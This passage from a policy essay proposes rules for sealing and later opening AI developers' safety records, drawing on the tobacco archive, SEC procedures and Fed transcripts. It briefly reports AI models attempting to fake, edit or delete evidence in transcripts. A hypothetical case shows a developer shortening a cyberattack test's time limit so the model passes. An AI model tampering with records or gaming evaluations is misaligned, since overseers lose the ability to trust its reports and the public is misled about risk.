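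The evidence best supports combining automatic test logs with a required, signed statement of reasons, and penalising a company that destroys either. The prospect of release can change what people say, as it did with the Fed's members. But it would affect test logs and signed statements less than free discussion, and these records could show what the decision-makers knew.

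## How a delayed-disclosure rule for AI could work

The sixth premise is that some delay would be long enough to make opening an AI developer's safety records safe and short enough to leave them useful. A rule would have to set the length of that delay and specify which records it covers, who keeps them in the meantime, who may read them and which stay closed permanently. Lawmakers would have precedents to draw on, because tobacco companies, publicly traded companies and the Federal Reserve have all handled confidential records under set terms.

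### Three sets of terms

The tobacco archive is the closest parallel because it holds private companies' own papers, which the companies fought to keep closed. In 1994 Minnesota sued the cigarette makers for the cost of treating sick smokers, and its lawyers demanded the industry's internal files. Carrier (2021), in *One final look inside the archive that exposed Big Tobacco*, counts 18 appeals by the industry, which eventually handed over 35 million pages. The lawyers used less than 2 per cent of the documents at trial. When the companies settled in 1998, just before the case went to the jury, they agreed to put the documents in depositories open to the public for ten years.

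A settlement with 46 other states followed that year (Idaho Attorney General, 2018). It required the companies to post the documents from the states' lawsuits on websites, at their own expense, until June 2010. They also had to add papers from any new case about smoking and health within 45 days and supply a searchable index. They could withhold privileged legal advice, trade secrets and some private information.

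In 2006 a federal judge found that tobacco companies had misled the public for years about the dangers of smoking. Their duty to publish their documents was then set to run until 2021. The library of the University of California, San Francisco, keeps a permanent copy of the documents. When the duty ended, Glantz counted about 15 million documents and 1,033 papers, books, reports and news stories based on them (*Tobacco documents*, 2021).

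Companies that sell shares to the American public have to file important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but they may want to keep a price or a formula secret. Under the procedure in the SEC's *Confidential Treatment Applications Submitted Pursuant to Rules 406 and 24b-2* (2019), a company files the contract with the omissions marked, gives the SEC a complete copy, and justifies both the secrecy and its proposed length. The company must not omit material information, meaning facts that would matter to an investor.

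When an SEC confidentiality order is about to expire, the company can file the full text or apply for more time. If the order is more than three years old, the company can also switch to a newer procedure, in which the company does the redacting and shows the SEC the original only on request. The SEC expected many companies, if not most, to switch. An order can therefore expire without any more of the text becoming public.

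According to its *Transcripts and other historical materials*, the Federal Reserve publishes a statement of its decision after each meeting, the minutes three weeks later, and the transcript after about five years. Members have several weeks to check the transcript for accuracy. Gaps in the published text show where the Fed has removed confidential information about foreign officials, businesses or other people.

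The wait can reach six years, as the Kansas City Fed's *A Corollary of Accountability* points out, because the Fed releases a whole calendar year of records at once and has no fixed release date. Some central banks wait much longer. The Federal Reserve's *What are the Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee?* (2017) lists a wait of ten years for the Bank of Japan and twenty for the European Central Bank.

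The Fed published its members' 2007–2015 economic forecasts after five years, with numbers in place of names, and scheduled the list matching numbers to names for release after ten. Junior staff at an AI developer might write more freely if their names were withheld for longer than what they wrote.

### What goes in the file

Minnesota's lawyers received their pages without an index and found documents about tobacco beetles among them. A rule that covered every message at an AI company would probably produce a larger and more disorganized set of documents, and somebody would have to check them all before release. In Scientific American's *History depends on records that weren't built to last*, a former litigation director at the US National Archives describes people waiting years, sometimes more than a decade, for complete answers to requests for government records. Officials have to find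 the files and then black out whatever the law exempts.

A more practical rule would require the developer to keep a decision file for each model and close it on the day of release. The file would contain the automatic test logs, the signed statement of reasons, any objections and the replies to them, and whatever else the person who approved the release had read. OpenAI has already promised to keep some of these records. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its promise to document reports to its internal safety advisory group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. The developer would still choose what went into the file, so an auditor would need to sample staff messages for objections that had been left out.

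Dick White's distinction between "what" and "how" could then divide the file. The "what" would cover who knew of a test result, when they knew, who objected and why the company went ahead. The "how" would cover the training method, the prompts that got round the safeguards, and any dangerous instructions the model had produced. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposed a similar division for immediate disclosure, in which companies would announce a model's major new capabilities without explaining how they had achieved them.

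As with ULTRA, a historian's verdict sometimes depends on how the work was done. If an engineer objected that a test was too easy, a historian would want to read the questions, but nobody should publish them if they are about making a virus. An expert with security clearance could read them instead and publish an opinion on whether the objection was fair.

The reasons for closing the file would also expire at different speeds.

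| Material | Main reason to keep it closed | When the reason ends |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, dates, objections and sign-offs | Embarrassment, lawsuits and staff careers | Gradually, over years |
| Training methods and computing plans | Competitors could copy them | When competitors know them or no longer want them |
| Ways round a model's safeguards | Attackers could use them | When they no longer work on any model in use |
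| Instructions for making a weapon | Attackers could use them | Perhaps never |
| Users' conversations | Privacy | Perhaps after the users' deaths |

A fixed date is a crude way to decide when to release most of these records. Thirty years would be far too long for a test score and might be too short for instructions for making a weapon. It would make more sense to release ways around a safeguard after an event, such as the withdrawal of the last model that shares the weakness. Much the same happened with Enigma as the last machines wore out.

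### Proving that nobody has altered the file

Readers of a sealed file need to know that nobody altered it while it was sealed. A cryptographic hash function can provide evidence of this. It turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, which is always 64 characters long in a common version called SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string. The string for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the string for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string, or to reconstruct a long document from its string.

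On the day it released a model, the developer would calculate the hash of the decision file and send it to an outside body, which would publish the hash and the date. *RFC 3161 Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001) sets out a standard for services that certify that data existed before a particular time. When the file was opened years later, anyone could recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one. Changing even a comma would change the hash, so a match would show that the file was the one the developer had on the day of release.

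Short documents need an extra step. If a sign-off can only read "approved" or "refused", an outsider could hash both words and see which result matches the published hash. To prevent this, the developer can add a long random number to the document before hashing it and keep the number in the sealed file. The published hash then reveals nothing about what the developer wrote but still commits the developer to it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) calls these two properties "hiding" and "binding".

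*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) points out that a matching hash does not prove who wrote a document or whether its contents are true, and that someone could suppress the real exchange and lodge a harmless substitute. If the Admiralty had hashed its 7.18 pm signal about the *Tirpitz* after the cut to Denning's sentence, the hash would prove only that the shortened signal was the one it sent.

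Hashes give only limited evidence that a file is complete. If the decision file included a numbered list of its 300 documents, nobody could later remove number 212 without creating a mismatch with the list or the original hash. But the hash would not reveal a memo that had never been listed. A dishonest developer could also lodge the hashes of two files, one frank and one flattering, and later open whichever suited it. To prevent this, the outside body would have to number the hashes it received and make the developer open the file behind each one.

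The hash has to be outside the developer's control because anyone who controls the storage could alter a record and recalculate every hash to match (*AuditWeave*, 2026). At an AI company, a model might have that control. Brömme, writing in response to the attack on Hugging Face, cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research that found attempts to fake, edit or delete evidence in transcripts.

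Certificates can also become unreliable over fifteen or thirty years, because codebreakers may find weaknesses in the mathematics behind them. The IETF's *RFC 4998*, an internet standard for long-term archives, describes how to renew a certificate. Before the old method fails, the archive obtains a new certificate that covers both the file and the old certificate.

### Keeping the file safe and readable

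If the developer deletes the file, the hash proves only that something is missing, so somebody else needs a copy. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, a study of the industry's joint organisations, concludes that its findings probably understate what those organisations did, because the tobacco companies had a history of destroying documents. AI developers would have to deposit the file on the day of release, before anybody knew whether it would be embarrassing.

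A regulator would be a poor choice as the only custodian, since the file might embarrass the regulator too. A university library might be better. Glantz reports that the tobacco companies' websites and the Minnesota depository were closing in 2021, and Carrier says the paper copies were to be destroyed. The library in San Francisco had already copied the documents.

To protect the file from a leak, the developer could encrypt it and split the key among, say, five bodies so that any three could open it together. No single body could then open the file early, and if two lost their parts of the key, the other three could still open it on time.

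A promise to keep records may also end with the company that made it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, reported with approval that Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its widely used models, the numbers that make up each trained model, for at least as long as the company exists. Later researchers could use the weights to repeat a safety test on the original model, whereas historians can't rerun a battle such as Alam el Halfa. If Anthropic failed, a buyer might want the weights but see no reason to pay for storing old meeting minutes.

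Depositing the file on the day of release would protect it if the company later went bankrupt. The rule would also have to hold the new owner to the original opening date after a merger, or a company could restart the waiting period by selling itself.

The file must also stay readable. Scientific American describes formats that become obsolete and cloud documents that archivists struggle to open without the owner's password and second login step. Converting an old file to a new format can introduce errors, as apparently happened to emails about Jeffrey Epstein that the US Justice Department released.

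Converting a file also changes its hash, so an archive that kept only the converted copy could no longer show that it matched the file from 2027. The archive would need to keep the original too. The developer could reduce the problem for test logs by depositing them as plain text with an explanation of every column.

### Vetted historians or everybody

A few vetted historians could read the whole file, including the "how", long before it was safe to publish. They could start within a year or two, while people still remembered the decision, and nobody would have to redact documents for them. Hinsley had this kind of access to the ULTRA files.

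The drawback is that other people have to trust the historians. Whoever appoints them can pick sympathetic ones, and officials or company lawyers may insist on clearing the text. Even an honest historian can make mistakes that nobody else can detect. O'Hara and Cernuschi could challenge Hinsley on the Mediterranean partly because they had other records to compare with his account.

Publishing records to everyone lets people ask questions that an official historian might never ask. The tobacco files have been useful to doctors, lawyers and students of advertising as well as historians. But a huge archive is hard to search. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of Philip Morris's internal papers, says it may have missed relevant documents because the archive is so fragmented and disorganised. It also says that tobacco companies often labelled papers as legal advice to avoid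 making them public.

Researchers can at least see that those papers exist. The UCSF Library's *Privileged and Confidential Documents* explains that the companies have to list what they withhold. The library's catalogue marks each withheld document with a lock, and a search sometimes turns up a public copy. An AI developer could publish a similar list on the day of release, giving each document a number, a date and a title that reveals nothing dangerous.

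Vetted access and general publication would work best in sequence. Vetted historians could read the complete file after two years and publish an account that cited documents by number. Three years later, most of the file would open, and anyone could check the account against the released documents. Historians would have a good reason to be careful if they expected this check, and readers would have to take the first account on trust for only three years.

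### A model released in March 2027

Suppose a developer called Larkfield is about to release a model. On 9 February 2027 its staff test whether the model can break into a simulated company network, and it succeeds in 3 of 20 attempts. A week later they run the test again with a limit of two hours per attempt instead of eight, and the model succeeds in none.

The next day, a 29-year-old engineer writes to the head of safety that the shorter limit explains the better score. The head of safety, who is 52, signs the release on 24 February after talking to the 61-year-old chief executive. The model comes out on 1 March, and its system card reports no successes in 20 attempts.

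The card is accurate, but the engineer was probably right. If the model still had a 15 per cent chance of success on each attempt, it would fail all twenty only about 4 per cent of the time. Whether the release was a sound decision depends on how the head of safety responded to the objection. The head of safety might have replied that real attackers would be detected within two hours, or that the release date could not move.

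| Files open | Who could use them | Ages of the engineer, the head of safety and the chief executive | What they could still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2029, after 2 years | Customers, regulators, courts and other developers | 31, 54 and 63 | The claim about a model that people may still be using |
| March 2032, after 5 years | Legislators, evaluators and perhaps courts | 34, 57 and 66 | Testing rules that rely on the two-hour limit, and the reputations of people still in charge |
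| March 2042, after 15 years | Historians and people reviewing old laws | 44, 67 and 76 | The accepted account of how developers tested their models |
| March 2057, after 30 years | Historians | 59, 82 and 91, if they are alive | The account of the decision, mostly from documents |

If an AI developer's safety records stayed sealed for thirty years, its head of safety would have roughly an even chance of living to see them opened, and its chief executive a much smaller one. The ULTRA archive opened after most of its main witnesses had died. Pound died in 1943 and Freyberg in 1963. Montgomery died in March 1976, fourteen months before the first signals reached the Public Record Office, so no historian could show him the decrypts and ask whether he had chosen his plan for Alam el Halfa before they arrived.

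A thirty-year wait would also give the error plenty of time to spread. Other developers might adopt Larkfield's two-hour limit because its model had apparently passed. Regulators might then write the limit into a standard. In 2057 people could learn from the memo how a bad test had become normal, but the models that had passed it would have been out of use for years.

A two-year delay might be too short for some of the file. The network attack might still work against real companies, and competitors might learn something from the training notes. The engineer might also be applying for a job with one of those competitors. By 2032 most of the commercial secrets would probably be out of date, and all three witnesses would still be young enough to question.

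No single delay suits Larkfield's whole file, so the sixth premise fails for a rule with one opening date. The premise is more plausible for a rule that opens the scores and reasons after about five years, junior employees' names somewhat later, and technical details only after a reviewer has judged them safe. The five-year figure is a judgement based on little evidence. The Federal Reserve has used that delay for decades, but it has no competitors trying to copy its methods.

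### The case for publishing now

Larkfield's customers would have wanted to know about the three successful attacks in March 2027. If a criminal used the model to break into a hospital's network that summer, publishing the engineer's memo in 2032 would not help the patients. This is the best objection to delayed disclosure, and it applies to any delay that outlasts the model's time on sale.

A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence adds that outsiders often don't know what to ask for. The writer had just run METR's assessment of the risk that AI companies would lose control of their models. METR had to prepare its questions in advance and show that each was relevant to the risk. Company lawyers and press staff checked the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. A friend of the writer compared this to inspecting a building's security without blueprints, by asking,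 "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

The post supports "total research transparency", an idea from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI may develop. The public could see nearly everything a company's researchers can see, except model weights, customer data and a few other sensitive things. Scientists could then notice dangers that nobody had thought to ask about. The writer concedes that this would wipe out extremely valuable business secrets and give up much of America's lead over China, and expects that a more limited system of outside audits will probably have to suffice.

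Late disclosure can still prevent harm if the dangerous practice continues. Minnesota's lawyers found an account of a 1958 visit to North America by scientists from British American Tobacco. All but one of the people they met believed that smoking caused lung cancer. The account became public forty years later, when tens of millions of Americans still smoked. The smoking rate among American adults fell from 25.5 per cent in 1994 to 13.7 per cent in 2018. Carrier gives the documents much of the credit but also mentions taxes, health warnings and smoke-free laws. Publication in 1958 would presumably have saved more people.

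So Larkfield should have published both test scores immediately, with the time limits, since no competitor could have done much with them. Delayed disclosure is more useful for the engineer's memo, the reply and the minutes, because staff would be even more guarded if they expected the public to read such documents the same week.

### Reporting in confidence and protecting methods

Another possibility is to disclose information only to people who can act on it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers send their risk assessments, incidents and near misses to governments, other developers and independent experts. Only governments would see commercially sensitive details of how developers train and use their models. Developers would have to contribute information to receive any, which would encourage them to take part.

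If confidential reporting worked, a government cybersecurity agency could have learned of Larkfield's first test before the release and asked for a third test with the eight-hour limit, which no historian could do. The details of the attack would have stayed with people able to protect them. Confidential reporting is clearly better for preventing harm than an archive that opens in 2032.

But somebody also has to judge the government. Suppose the agency received the engineer's memo in February 2027 and did nothing, because the minister wanted an American company to release its model first. The agency and Larkfield would then both have reasons to keep the memo closed. A disclosure date fixed in advance would let outsiders find out what happened without the consent of either.

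Companies have a good case for keeping their methods secret while competitors can still use them. A developer that spends years on a training technique may not develop another if the first becomes public on a fixed date. A hostile government would also read the disclosure.

A company will usually think its secrets are still valuable. The SEC's older procedure handles this problem better than the tobacco settlement did, because the company must give a reason and a time limit, and do so again when the time runs out. A rule for AI could copy that procedure without the option of switching to redactions that nobody routinely checks. It would also have to make developers keep the withheld text for longer than the five years California requires.

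### How a delay could become an excuse

A developer facing awkward questions about a test could reply that the file will open in 2032. Burke Trend saw a similar advantage in commissioning the official history of wartime intelligence. Charnock and colleagues propose letting the public see some facts about internal models after a short delay. If the law mentioned five years, companies might treat that as the normal wait for those facts too.

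The rule would therefore have to set its date as a deadline and leave every existing duty to publish in force. It could also require a developer to open part of a file early if that part described a danger in a model still in use. Often only the developer would know that such a passage existed, so the auditor who checked the file on the day of release would need the power to tell a regulator about it.
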